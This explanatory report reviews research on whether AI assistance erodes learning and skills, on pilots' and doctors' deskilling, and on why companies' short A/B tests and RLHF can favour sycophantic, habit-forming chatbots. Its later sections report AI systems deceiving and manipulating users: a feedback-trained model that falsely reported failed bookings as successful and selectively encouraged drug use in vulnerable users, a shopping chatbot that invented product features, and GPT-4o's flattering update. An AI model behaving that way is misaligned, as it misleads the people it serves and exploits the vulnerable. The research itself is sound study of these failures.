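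Studies that don't assign AI use at random can make the harm look much larger. *Argus* (2026) scored students' homework on how likely it was to have been done by AI, and compared those scores with exam marks. Students whose homework scores averaged below 5 got 73.6% in their exams, while those above 50 got 42.5%. Much of this 31-point gap might have existed without AI, because struggling students have more reason to use it. In the proof course, once everyone had access, students with less confidence in their own ability used the tools more.

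### Do people lose the skill or stop trying?

People may do badly after losing an AI assistant because they learned less, or because they no longer feel like making the effort. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) tried to measure both in three experiments with 1,222 Americans recruited online.

In the first experiment, participants worked through 12 fraction problems. One group could ask GPT-5, which already had the solutions. The researchers then removed the AI without warning, and everyone did three more problems alone. People could skip any problem, and the researchers used skipping as a measure of giving up. The other experiments followed the same plan, but the third used questions from reading tests.

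| Test after the AI was gone | Solved, AI group | Solved, control group | Skipped, AI group | Skipped, control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, fractions | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Experiment 2, fractions | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% (could be chance) |
| Experiment 3, reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first result is unreliable because of whom the researchers excluded. They left out anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, as well as people who failed an attention check. Someone who couldn't do fractions could easily solve three problems with AI but not without it. The exclusions removed 6 of the 191 people in the AI group and 43 of the 163 controls, so the remaining controls were probably better at fractions to begin with than the remaining AI group.

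The second experiment fixed this by testing everyone on three easy problems before the AI appeared. Exclusions were then about equal, at 12% and 13%. The gap in problems solved fell from 17 percentage points to 6, which suggests that much of the first gap came from the exclusions. The second experiment also changed the screen so that the control group lost a panel of information when the AI group lost the assistant, which may have reduced the gap too.

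Missed practice doesn't easily explain the result of the reading experiment. Answering five questions without help doesn't make an adult a noticeably better reader, yet the control group did 13 points better than the AI group. The people who had lost the AI probably tried less hard. Their pay didn't depend on their answers, so they had little reason to persist, and some may have been annoyed at losing the help.

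Practice may have mattered more with fractions. The control group worked through 11 problems alone and saw the correct solution after each mistake. People who copied correct answers from the AI did neither. The experiment can't separate the effect of lost practice from that of lost motivation. It also doesn't show how long either effect lasts, because participants took the test immediately after losing access to the AI.

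### Does it matter how people use the AI?

At the end of the second experiment, Liu and colleagues asked people in the AI group how they had used the assistant. The 61% who had mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the test problems. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as the control group's 77%. This may mean that asking for answers does the harm and asking for hints doesn't, but the comparison doesn't prove it.

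However, people chose how to use the AI. Those who said they hadn't used it at all solved 89% of the test problems, 12 points more than the controls. Neither group had any help, so the non-users must have been better at fractions or more motivated from the start, even though the three easy problems beforehand showed no significant difference between the groups. People who asked for answers may likewise have been weaker or less interested.

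The random comparison still implies that the AI made some people do worse. If it had no effect on those who ignored it or asked for hints, the people who asked for answers must account for the entire 6-point average loss. They would then have lost about 10 points on average, slightly less than the 12-point gap between them and the controls. If asking for hints also did some harm, the loss from asking for answers would be smaller.

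Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the programmers' screens and sorted most of those with AI into six groups.

| How programmers used the AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it check or fix their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
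| Had it write code, then asked about the code | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |

The first three groups together averaged about 33% on the quiz, and the last three about 69%, roughly the same as programmers without AI. The slowest group learned the least, so time alone doesn't explain the difference. Typing out the AI's code instead of pasting it made no notable difference, which suggests that learning depends on thinking about the code.

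But these groups have between two and seven people, who again chose their own approach. A programmer who already understood this kind of code would find it easier to ask good questions about it. Anthropic says the analysis doesn't show that the way people used AI caused their scores.

The Turkish trial is better evidence that the form of help matters, because the researchers decided which pupils got the chatbot and which got the tutor. But the hints may not explain the whole difference between the two groups, since the tutor also had the correct solutions and the chatbot didn't.

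### When AI helps people learn

*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) found that ordinary chatbots can improve learning. The researchers gave 211 students at Middlebury College in the United States up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. A randomly chosen half were allowed to use AI, and about two-thirds of them did. Everyone then took a test without AI and came back about a week later for a longer one.

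Students who had been allowed AI answered 63% of the questions correctly on the first test, compared with 56% for the others. A week later, the AI group got 55% and the others got 50%. Both differences amount to 0.27 SD, with plausible ranges from close to zero to about 0.5. At the second session, when nobody had AI, the AI group's essays were significantly better in style and in relevance to the question. Their overall quality was also higher, but that difference could be due to chance.

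The result may differ from the Turkish one because the tasks were different. The Turkish pupils learned by solving the problems, so a chatbot that solved them took away the practice they needed. The Middlebury students had to learn facts and ideas and write an essay. They used ChatGPT mostly to explain concepts, spent less of their time writing and more reading and looking things up, and enjoyed the work more.

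Some of the gain on the first test may have come from cheating. Students in the AI group were 12.6 percentage points more likely to break the rules on that test, and Contractor and Reyes estimate that this accounts for at most about a third of their advantage. But cheating on the first test doesn't explain higher scores a week later very well.

A bigger limitation is that students in the laboratory had a fixed limit on study time and little else to do. At home, many students use AI to finish sooner. One session without AI raised test scores by 1.02 SD, and AI added roughly a quarter of that. If learning is proportional to time, students with AI could learn as much as those without it in about 79% of the time, or 26 minutes instead of the average 33. Students who used AI to finish faster than that would learn less than they would have without it. Contractor and Reyes say that their results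 don't imply that widespread AI use will raise learning overall.

The results also varied among students. Students with the lowest college grades or admissions test scores gained almost nothing from AI. Those who had AI do the work for them wrote much better essays (by 0.54 SD) while they had it, but a week later their essays were no better than those of students without AI. Like the programmers, these students had chosen how to use AI.

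Contractor and Reyes combined 22 estimates from 13 other randomised trials that tested people without AI after they had learned with it, and found an average gain of 0.18 SD. Losses tended to come from trials where AI could do the practice for the learner, and gains from trials that used it more like a coach. In classrooms where teachers guided pupils' use of a chatbot, test scores rose by 0.21 to 0.26 SD.

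Many of the trials behind this average tested tools designed for teaching, so it doesn't describe what happens when a typical student opens ChatGPT. Restricting students' use of AI doesn't always help them learn, either. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* describes a trial with 334 economics students in which unlimited use of an AI tutor raised exam scores by 0.34 SD, while a restricted version raised them by 0.13 SD, a gain that could be due to chance. In another trial, students with either ChatGPT or a special tutor did better on an exercise but learned no more than students with neither.

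Some of the most impressive results depend on what the AI is compared with. According to KQED's *An AI Tutor Helped Harvard Students Learn More Physics in Less Time*, a group of fewer than 200 undergraduates learned more than twice as much with an AI tutor in their rooms as in their usual physics class. This suggests that the tutor was better than the class, but it doesn't show whether students would have learned just as much from the same well-designed lesson without AI.

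*ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* describes an experiment in which 274 people practised maths with help written by ChatGPT, help written by human tutors or no help. ChatGPT's help led to a learning gain of 17%, compared with 1.85% for no help. The difference between the gains from ChatGPT's help and the tutors' help could be due to chance. So reading a solution can teach people something if they study it rather than just copy the result.

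### Staff who kept their gains when the tool failed

Workers can also learn from AI on the job. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 customer-support staff, many of whom got a tool that suggested replies during customer chats. The tool raised the number of problems staff solved per hour by 15% on average. New staff benefited most. Those who had the tool from the start were solving 2.5 problems an hour after two months, while those without it took eight to ten months to reach that rate.

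The tool's outages suggest that staff were learning from it, not only copying its good suggestions. It sometimes failed for anything from a few minutes to a few hours, leaving staff to handle chats alone. During these failures, those who had used it for only a month were hardly any faster than before they got it, while those who had used it for three months were clearly faster.

The improvement appeared among staff who had followed the suggestions closely, but not among those who often ignored them. The tool was trained on conversations by the company's best workers, so it could show a newcomer how an expert would reply. Staff also saw immediately how the customer reacted. They still had to decide whether to use each suggestion, and on average they followed only 38%.

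The failures weren't a planned experiment, and the estimates are imprecise. Chats were about 15% to 25% shorter than before during failures, but only 10% to 15% shorter when the tool was working. Staff are unlikely to have been faster without the tool, so the chats during failures were probably different in some way, perhaps simpler. The researchers also had no record of whether each of these chats solved the customer's problem, which a short chat may not do.

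The usual training at the company was also weak. Managers reviewed a few conversations a week, and often told staff they were too slow without explaining how to improve. The tool may have taught people more than this training did, but less than an experienced colleague would have. Even so, the results are evidence of learning that grew over months, whereas most of the experiments that found a loss lasted less than two hours.

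### Missed learning and lost ability

Suppose a pupil can solve 20 out of 100 maths problems in the morning. An afternoon of practice with a book would raise this to 32, but practice with a chatbot raises it only to 27. The pupil has still improved, and the 5-point shortfall is missed learning. If the pupil fell from 20 to 15, that would be deskilling, the loss of an ability the person already had.

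In both the Turkish trial and the coding trial, people missed out on learning skills they didn't yet have. The pupils were practising topics they hadn't mastered, and the programmers were using a library that was new to them. The adults in the fractions experiments already had the skill, but fifteen minutes is too short a time to forget how to subtract fractions, so less practice and less effort better explain their results.

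In all these cases, the researchers found the loss as soon as they tested for it, so it isn't a delayed harm. Whether many such losses would add up to a delayed harm depends on how each lesson affects the next.

The chatbot in Turkey lowered pupils' scores by 5.4 points on topics that made up about 15% of the curriculum, which would lower their score on an exam covering the whole term by about 0.8 points. If pupils used the chatbot for all their practice, they might be 5.4 points behind on every topic, but the gap would be the same a year later if no topic depended on another. The gap would widen if missing one topic made the next harder to learn, as often happens in maths, where a pupil who is weak at fractions will struggle with algebra. It could narrow if pupils went back before an important exam and studied what they had missed.

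The gap would also widen if falling behind led people to use AI more. Liu and colleagues suggest this could happen because working alone feels slower and harder once people are used to getting answers in seconds, so they ask for help again. They also have fewer chances to find out what they can do by themselves. The higher rates of skipping in two of the three experiments fit this idea, but the experiments didn't let people choose to go back to the AI.

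In the proof course, less confident students sent the chatbot more messages, and students who sent more messages did worse on the next exam. This could be the start of a loop in which poor results reduce confidence and lead to more use. But the students chose how much to use the chatbot, and weak preparation could explain both the low confidence and the low marks.

Results from later tests are mixed. Liu and colleagues cite a trial by Barcaui (2025) in which undergraduates who had used ChatGPT for their coursework did worse afterwards, and describe the loss as lasting. Contractor and Reyes found a gain that was still there after a week, and cite two other trials in which people who had learned with AI did better by 0.41 SD, one after a day and the other after a week. These results all concern people who are still learning, rather than people with an established skill they could lose, such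 as an engineer who learned to find faults in code before AI assistants existed.

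## Do skilled people lose abilities they hand to AI, and does it matter?

Skilled people probably do lose some abilities when a machine takes over the work, but the evidence comes mainly from research on airline pilots, and there is little on AI itself. In the Polish study mentioned earlier, doctors working without AI found fewer precancerous growths after an AI tool was introduced than before, but studies in Norway and Japan found no such fall. Whether a loss matters depends on the skill. Most people can manage without long division, but a pilot whose instruments fail has little time to remember how to fly without them.

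### The Polish colonoscopy study

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the large bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. At the end of 2021, four Polish centres installed an AI tool that marks suspicious spots on the screen. It switched on automatically on randomly chosen days and stayed off on the others.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before AI was introduced and the three months after. The 19 doctors had an average of almost 28 years' experience. They found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before AI was introduced, and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) when working without it afterwards. The fall was 6.0 percentage points, with a plausible range of 1.6 to 10.5.

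Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who get used to the tool become less motivated and less focused without it. But the random choice of days doesn't show this, because it determined only which patients got AI, not whether they came before or after the tool arrived. The later patients were slightly younger, which makes adenomas less likely, but more of them were men, which makes adenomas more likely. Adjusting for age and sex hardly changed the result. However, the researchers didn't know why 37% of the patients had been referred, so the groups could have differed in other ways.

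One likely cause of such a difference is that Poland suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022. This freed appointments for people on waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 before the tool was introduced to 1,382 afterwards, counting those done with and without AI. People who had been waiting may have been less likely to have adenomas. Doctors may also have rushed, though the extra patients partly replaced screening patients, so the total workload may not have risen much. The study has no data on how long doctors spent looking.

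Something else seems to have changed too. Even on days when the tool was on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, down from 28.4% before they had it. In an earlier trial, the same tool had raised detection by about a fifth, which would have taken 28.4% to about 34%. The simpler explanation is that the new patients had fewer adenomas to find, though the doctors may instead have become so inattentive that even the AI couldn't make up for it.

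Detection rates fell most at the two centres where they had been highest, by 12.1 and 8.4 points. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that these centres may just have had an unusually good autumn. But the two centres that started with low rates got slightly worse, when they should have improved if luck were the whole explanation.

Even if the doctors got worse, they may have missed mainly the less dangerous growths. Their detection rate for advanced adenomas, the kind most likely to become cancer, was about 0.06 per colonoscopy in both periods. But advanced adenomas are rare, so the study could have failed to detect a change in this rate of up to about half.

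*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, found only one study, the Polish one, with direct evidence that AI had eroded doctors' skills. It also added seasonal variation to the rival explanations. Budzyń and two co-authors called their own study "hypothesis-generating" in a reply to several letters, including one from van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) that has the same title as the study.

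### Norway and Japan

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), a Norwegian study, is the closest thing to a replication. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had an AI tool, while they used it and after they stopped using it. The researchers counted patients with at least one polyp (a growth on the bowel wall) of 5 mm or more.

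| Share of patients in whom doctors found a growth | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after getting used to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced doctors | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither Norwegian group did significantly worse after giving up the tool. The less experienced doctors seem to have improved, but most of that gain disappears after adjusting for differences between the patients. For the experienced doctors, a rough calculation gives a plausible range from a 5-point fall to a 3-point rise, so a loss as large as the Polish one looks unlikely, but a smaller one is possible.

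The Norwegian doctors had stopped using the tool completely, while the Polish doctors still had it on some days. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may fade once the tool is gone. This would make sense if the Polish doctors had stopped concentrating because they were used to getting help. But the Norwegian study didn't test doctors without AI during the months they used it, so it can't show that they lost any ability and then recovered it.

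The experienced Norwegians may also have been at less risk of losing skill. The tool didn't improve their detection, perhaps because they paid little attention to it. And a study that counts only polyps of 5 mm or more would miss a decline in spotting smaller ones.

Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, looked for a slower loss of skill. They analysed 4,712 patients over three years at a Japanese centre that put AI in half of its colonoscopy rooms. Detection in the rooms without AI did not decline, and the doctors who were best at finding adenomas beforehand maintained a high rate. This is evidence against a loss that deepens over the years, but three more years of practice might have improved the doctors' skills and hidden some harm from the tool.

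### Which skills do pilots lose?

Airline pilots have relied on automation for decades. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) describes a 1971 study in which pilots learned to fly by instruments and then were kept from flying for four months. Afterward, they could still scan the instruments and handle the controls well, but they had become significantly worse at mental tasks such as remembering procedures, keeping track of the plane's position and noticing when something was wrong.

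Casner and colleagues tested whether automation has a similar effect on pilots who never stop flying. They put 16 working Boeing 747 pilots, with an average of almost 18,000 hours in the air, into a simulator. The pilots could mostly still fly by hand, though only two ever practised with all the automatic aids off. They had much more trouble navigating without the flight computer, and only one of the 16 completed an arrival, an approach and an abandoned landing without a significant error.

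The researchers also blocked the sensors that measure airspeed and disabled the system that would have warned of the fault. Every pilot noticed something was wrong, yet all but one let the plane get close to a stall, in which the wings lose lift, and half of them set off the stall warning at least four times.

The study didn't test the pilots before they had automation, so it can't show how much skill they had lost. Some may never have been good at handling a failure like this. But all 16 had trained extensively in the older way of navigating, and none still practised it. Pilots whose minds wandered more in the simulator made more navigation errors, so following along while the computer works may help preserve the skill.

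Manual flying skills can fade too. In *Flying the Needles*, Haslbeck and Hörmann (2016) had 126 randomly selected airline pilots fly an approach by hand. Recent practice predicted their performance better than total flying experience or time since flight school did. Long experience therefore doesn't fully protect a skill that a pilot has stopped using.

This result also suggests that practice can restore a rusty skill, but it doesn't show that retraining works, because pilots who fly well by hand may choose to do it more often. In the 747 study, pilots who sometimes practised with puzzling instrument readings in refresher courses handled the failures no better than the others. Casner and colleagues suggest that the courses may cover only a few familiar failures. If so, retraining may restore the responses pilots rehearse but not a general ability to work out what has gone wrong.

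### Why self-reports are weak evidence

In a 2025 survey, Hao-Ping Lee and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft collected 936 examples of how 319 knowledge workers used AI at work. The workers mostly said that thinking took less effort with AI. Those who trusted the AI more reported less critical thinking, and those with more confidence in their own ability reported more.

This survey asked workers how much effort they made when using AI, but it didn't test what they could do without AI. It therefore can't show that AI makes workers worse at thinking, though people often cite it as evidence of that. The workers also said that some of their effort had moved from finding information to checking it. Like other one-off surveys, this one can't show whether the trust in AI or the drop in critical thinking came first.

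People can also lose a skill without noticing. The Flight Safety Foundation describes a study of 30 airline pilots who believed they were still highly skilled at flying by instruments. When they flew five basic manoeuvres without automation, their performance on every one was below the standard for a US airline pilot's certificate. *Investigating Writing Professionals' Relationships with Generative AI* (2026) asks writers what they do to keep their skills up. It does not ask how much skill they have lost, partly because they might not know.

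Self-reports can mislead in both directions. Scientific American cites a survey in which 77% of US physicians said they worried about losing skills by relying too much on AI. That figure does not show how many physicians have lost skills.

Interviews can suggest how a loss of skill might compound. In *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (2026), a physicist said, "I always check the AI, and sometimes doubt myself even when I disagree." People who trust their own judgement less have more reason to rely on the tool, even if their judgement is as good as ever.

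### Does the loss reverse, and does it deepen?

Nobody knows yet how much it matters if skilled people lose abilities they hand to AI. It probably depends on what they have lost. A doctor who has stopped concentrating may recover within days of losing the tool, but an accountant who has forgotten a procedure will have to learn it again. Relearning usually takes less time than learning did, as the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus showed in the 1880s by memorising lists of nonsense syllables. This should make the problem less serious for experienced workers than for learners, who may never have acquired the skill.

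Researchers also don't know how the loss changes with years of use. The Polish study covered only three months with the tool. The accountants described earlier had used their software for more than a decade, but the study tested them only at the end, so most of the forgetting could have happened in the first year. To answer both questions, researchers would have to give AI to randomly chosen professionals for different lengths of time, test them without it, then take it away and test them again.

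### The case that it doesn't matter

People gave up mental arithmetic when calculators became cheap, and few regret it. Tanner (2026), in *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*, describes a similar change in surgery. Nabil Chehade, a surgeon, used to worry that younger colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery wouldn't know how to open a patient's abdomen if something went wrong. Fifteen or twenty years later, surgeons can deal with many of those complications without opening the abdomen.

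Losing a skill can also free people to do something more useful, which Van de Sande and colleagues call "skill reallocation". A doctor who puts less effort into scanning the screen for growths can put more into moving the camera so that it shows the whole bowel. The researchers argue that this shift becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the abilities doctors need when AI is unavailable or misleading.

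The benefit of a tool when it is on can also outweigh the harm from lost skill when it is off. GI & Hepatology News' *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds* describes a study of American veterans' hospitals that randomly assigned 42 sites to receive an AI tool and 97 to go without. Adenoma detection rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at the sites with the tool and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at the others, a gain of 4.9 points relative to the sites without it. If doctors gained 4.9 points with the tool on and lost 6 with it off, as in Poland, they would still find adenomas in more patients overall unless the tool was off for more than about 45% of colonoscopies.

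This calculation could be too optimistic. In Poland, detection was lower than before even with the tool on. Finding more adenomas also doesn't necessarily prevent more cancer. *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the Japanese study, reports that doctors found more large adenomas, and more than twice as many invasive cancers, in the patients examined without AI, and suggests that AI may distract doctors with trivial growths. But cancers are often hard to miss, so the two groups of patients may have differed to begin with.

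The argument is strongest where AI is better than the expert. Tanner cites a study in which o1-preview, a 2024 OpenAI model, matched or outperformed doctors at diagnosis, and newer models are far more capable. If AI gives a patient a better diagnosis, it may matter little that the doctor can no longer diagnose alone.

### The case that it does

One reason the loss of skill may matter is that someone has to catch the AI's mistakes. Suppose an AI is right in 95 of 100 cases. A skilled reviewer catches three of its five mistakes but overrules one correct answer, so 97 cases end up right. If the reviewer loses skill, they might catch only one mistake and overrule three correct answers. Then 93 cases end up right, two fewer than with no reviewer.

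But this reply gets weaker as AI improves. If the AI is right in 99 cases out of 100, the skilled reviewer, who catches 60% of its mistakes, saves 0.6 cases on average but still overrules about one correct answer, and so does slightly more harm than good. A reviewer is still useful for problems this arithmetic leaves out, such as an AI that answers the wrong question or makes the same mistake in thousands of cases at once. Noticing these requires a broad understanding of the work more than speed at doing it.

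Tools also fail. Leonidov (2025), in *Methods for Preventing the Degradation of Manual Flying Skills*, counted 73 cases between 2010 and 2024 in which airline crews lost control of a plane. In 41, reports cited poor manual flying, wrong control inputs or slowness to recognise what the plane was doing. Crews can make these errors without having lost any skill to automation. Loss of control is rare, at about one case in every six million flight hours, but it is often deadly. Thirty such accidents killed 949 people over five years.

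People also value being able to do things for themselves. A novelist who let an AI write every chapter might sell more books and still feel that they had given up the part of the job they loved. This is a loss even if the tool never fails, but its size depends on the person, and most people don't feel it about skills like long division.

Losing a skill also makes it harder to stop using the product. Suppose an assistant saves an engineer 10 hours of work a month. Two years later, the engineer is so rusty that working alone would take 10 hours a month longer than it used to. The assistant now seems to save 20 hours, although the engineer gets no more done with it than before. If the monthly price rose to the value of 15 hours' work, the engineer would still pay, but would be 5 hours a month worse off than if they had never started. The product would then meet all three conditions of the test: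 an early gain, a later loss and a lost skill that keeps the engineer using it. Competition makes such a price rise less likely, because the engineer could switch to another company's assistant. But competition wouldn't help if every assistant became expensive, or if an employer banned them all.

### Which skills are worth keeping?

Losing a skill matters least when the task is narrow, the tool is reliable, and people have time to find another way if it fails. Arithmetic is the clearest example. Remembering the exact commands of a programming language is probably another, since an engineer can look them up. Spotting small growths in the bowel may be a third if AI becomes standard in colonoscopy, because a hospital could usually postpone the procedure when the tool is down.

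Losing a skill matters more when people may need it without warning, as pilots do, or need it to judge the AI's work. A software engineer who can't code a tree data structure from memory has lost little, but one who can no longer tell why a program is failing has to trust whatever the assistant suggests. The studies of pilots are worrying for this reason. The pilots mostly kept their skill at the controls, which an autopilot can replace, but were much worse at tracking the situation and working out what had gone wrong, the skills they would need most when the automation failed.

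## Would a company notice the harm, and would it pay to prevent it?

If a slow harm drives customers away, a company can detect it with a long enough test and has good reason to fix it. A harm that leads people to use the product more is easier to miss, because the extra use looks like success. Preventing that kind of harm may also cost the company money.

### Why short tests favour early appeal

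Online companies choose between versions of a product by running A/B tests, randomised trials that compare how much customers click, spend or come back with each version. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports what 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities know about these tests. Large platforms run at least 10,000 a year, and most last two weeks or less.

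Suppose a company tests a warmer AI companion. People enjoy it in the first week and talk to it longer, so the company releases it to everyone. If their enjoyment then fades, as it did with the warm models in Kirk's trial, nobody is left on the old version for comparison. A drop in use six months later could be due to the new version, the season or a competitor. The next test starts from the warmer version, so over many tests the product can accumulate features that people like at first.

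Most of the experts thought that short tests rarely point in the wrong direction. In an analysis of 200 tests at Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95% of the time. But a harm can take much longer than two months to appear, and Sigerson and colleagues accept that systematic public evidence is scarce. They also describe several reversals:

| Change | Early result | Later result |
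|---|---|---|
| Facebook stopped penalising clickbait and other low-quality posts for some users | Views up by about 0.4% after a month | Less activity overall after two years |
| YouTube ranked trashy videos lower | Watch time down by 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time higher than in the comparison group after three months |
| Facebook sent only relevant notifications | Less time on the site | More time on the site after a year |
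| Bing deliberately gave worse search results | More effort spent rewording searches | Users came back less often |

The Bing result shows that making a product worse can increase a measure of its use. People who can't find what they want search again, so the number of searches rises. *Pitfalls of Long-Term Online Controlled Experiments* warns that a search engine could gain market share this way in the short term while driving its users away.

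In all four cases, people eventually used the worse version less, so a company that waited long enough could see its mistake. With a compounding harm, the harmful version would instead look better the longer the test ran.

### How Google learned to show fewer ads

Google designed tests to check whether people who see bad adverts gradually learn to ignore adverts in general, and found that they do (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015, *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*). A short test would miss this effect, because showing more adverts brings in more clicks before people have learned to ignore them.

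Running the test for longer wasn't enough, because over several months seasonal changes and other updates altered the immediate effect of the adverts by more than the slow change the researchers were looking for. So they gave one of two groups the new adverts for about three months, then showed both groups the same adverts. Any remaining difference in how often the groups clicked had to come from what people had learned during those three months.

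This method produces no result until the three months are over. To follow the change as it happened, the researchers also showed the new adverts to a different random group of people each day. They saw the same adverts that day as the long-term group, but were used to the old ones. If the long-term group clicked less than the one-day group, it had learned to ignore adverts.

Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015) report in *Focus on the Long-Term* that people's willingness to click on adverts depended on the quality of the adverts they had already seen or clicked, including the pages those adverts led to. This willingness changed gradually and then levelled off. Google changed its advert auction to give more weight to quality, and cut the number of adverts on its mobile search pages by about half over two years. Hohnhold and O'Brien say this was good for both users and the business.

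Many platforms also withhold new features from a small "holdout" group of users for months or years. *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* explains that this lets a company measure the combined long-term effect of many changes. Facebook, for example, has shown no adverts to about 0.5% of its users since 2013. If the changes harm users slowly, the gap between the holdout group and everyone else should widen over time. But the company has to maintain an old version of the product and withhold improvements from some customers, and it may struggle to tell which change caused the harm.

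An AI company could use Google's method to look for habit formation. It could give a random group of users a warmer companion for three months, then move everyone to the same model. If the first group still talks to the companion more than other users do, the warmer version has probably strengthened their habit.

That test still wouldn't show whether the habit was bad for users. Google measured clicks, which it already records because it sells them to advertisers, but an AI company would have to survey its users and test their skills to find out.

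### How training can reward flattery

AI companies also shape their models through training, commonly with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare two replies to the same message and choose the better one. The company trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict their choices, then trains the chatbot to write replies that the reward model scores highly.

Suppose a user makes a false claim, and the chatbot can either agree with it or correct it. Write r for the score that the reward model gives each reply. In the usual version of the method, the scores are set so that:

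chance that people prefer agreement = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_agree − r_correct))

Training can turn raters' mild preference for agreement into a strong tendency in the chatbot. If raters prefer agreement 60% of the time, the odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5 to 1. Training then multiplies the chatbot's odds of agreeing by 1.5ᵏ, where k measures how strongly the company trains it towards high scores. A chatbot that initially agrees 20% of the time has odds of 1 to 4. At k = 5, training multiplies those odds by about 7.6, so the chatbot then agrees 65% of the time.

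In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove a more general version of this result. Training makes a model more sycophantic if agreeing with false claims tends to score higher than correcting them, and less sycophantic if the reverse is true. Real preferences seem to lean towards agreement. Sharma and colleagues, cited in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), found that people were more likely to prefer replies that matched the user's views.

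A second problem is that people usually rate a reply before they know how the advice turns out. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied this in *RLHS* with chatbots that gave shopping advice. A larger language model played the customers and rated the service right after each conversation. As training went on, the ratings rose but the purchases got worse, until customers would, on average, have done better to buy nothing. One chatbot claimed that televisions had a feature the customer wanted when none did.

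The researchers then let the simulated customers see how a purchase would turn out before rating the advice. Both the ratings and the purchases improved, and a study with human participants also favoured this method. But it is much easier to simulate whether a television has the right screen than how a year with a companion will affect someone's friendships.

Training on users' ratings can also harm a few people while leaving the average almost unchanged. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. The model learned to claim that failed bookings had succeeded, and to encourage drug use in people who wanted approval for it. Even when only 2% of users rewarded such encouragement, it learned to identify them and behave well with everyone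 else.

The manipulative models often did no worse than before on standard tests for sycophancy and offensive language. However, the descriptions of vulnerable users included hints that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Real vulnerable users may be harder to identify.

Experiments confirm that people can like a chatbot that is bad for their relationships. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants who talked to a sycophantic AI about a conflict became less willing to repair it. Yet they rated its replies higher, trusted it more and said they were more likely to use it again.

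*Optimising for Flourishing* (Ruan, Teubner and Bremen, 2026) describes a three-week trial with a similar result. People assigned to more sycophantic chatbots ended up less satisfied with seeing others in person and more likely to return to the chatbot. A company that judged the two versions by return visits would have picked the more sycophantic one.

### The GPT-4o update

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing a sycophantic update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The update had passed both kinds of check, but OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) admits that it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By 27 April the company had decided that something was wrong. It changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version the next day.

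The update changed several things at once, including how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. One of them added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signals. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The ratings probably made the problem worse, because users sometimes prefer agreeable replies.

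Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, and its research on emotional reliance wasn't yet part of the launch process. It released the update because users had responded well, a decision it later described as "the wrong call". In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

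OpenAI noticed within days because this flattery was obvious in individual replies. A model that flattered people a little less might have stayed in use for months. Nobody could spot a gradual loss of friends or skills by reading one conversation.

### What AI companies say they measure

After withdrawing the update, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to its launch checks and would block a release over problems with a model's behaviour, even if A/B tests looked good. In August 2025, it said in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* that it cared more about whether people had done what they came to do than about how long they stayed. But it also said it tracked whether they returned daily, weekly or monthly as a sign that ChatGPT was useful, although a person who depends on ChatGPT would also return daily.

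In October 2025, OpenAI announced that it would add emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for new models. It estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to it, which amounts to about 1.2 million of the 800 million weekly users the company reported at the time. The tests check how a model replies to someone who seems too attached, but they don't follow users for months to see whether their attachment grows.

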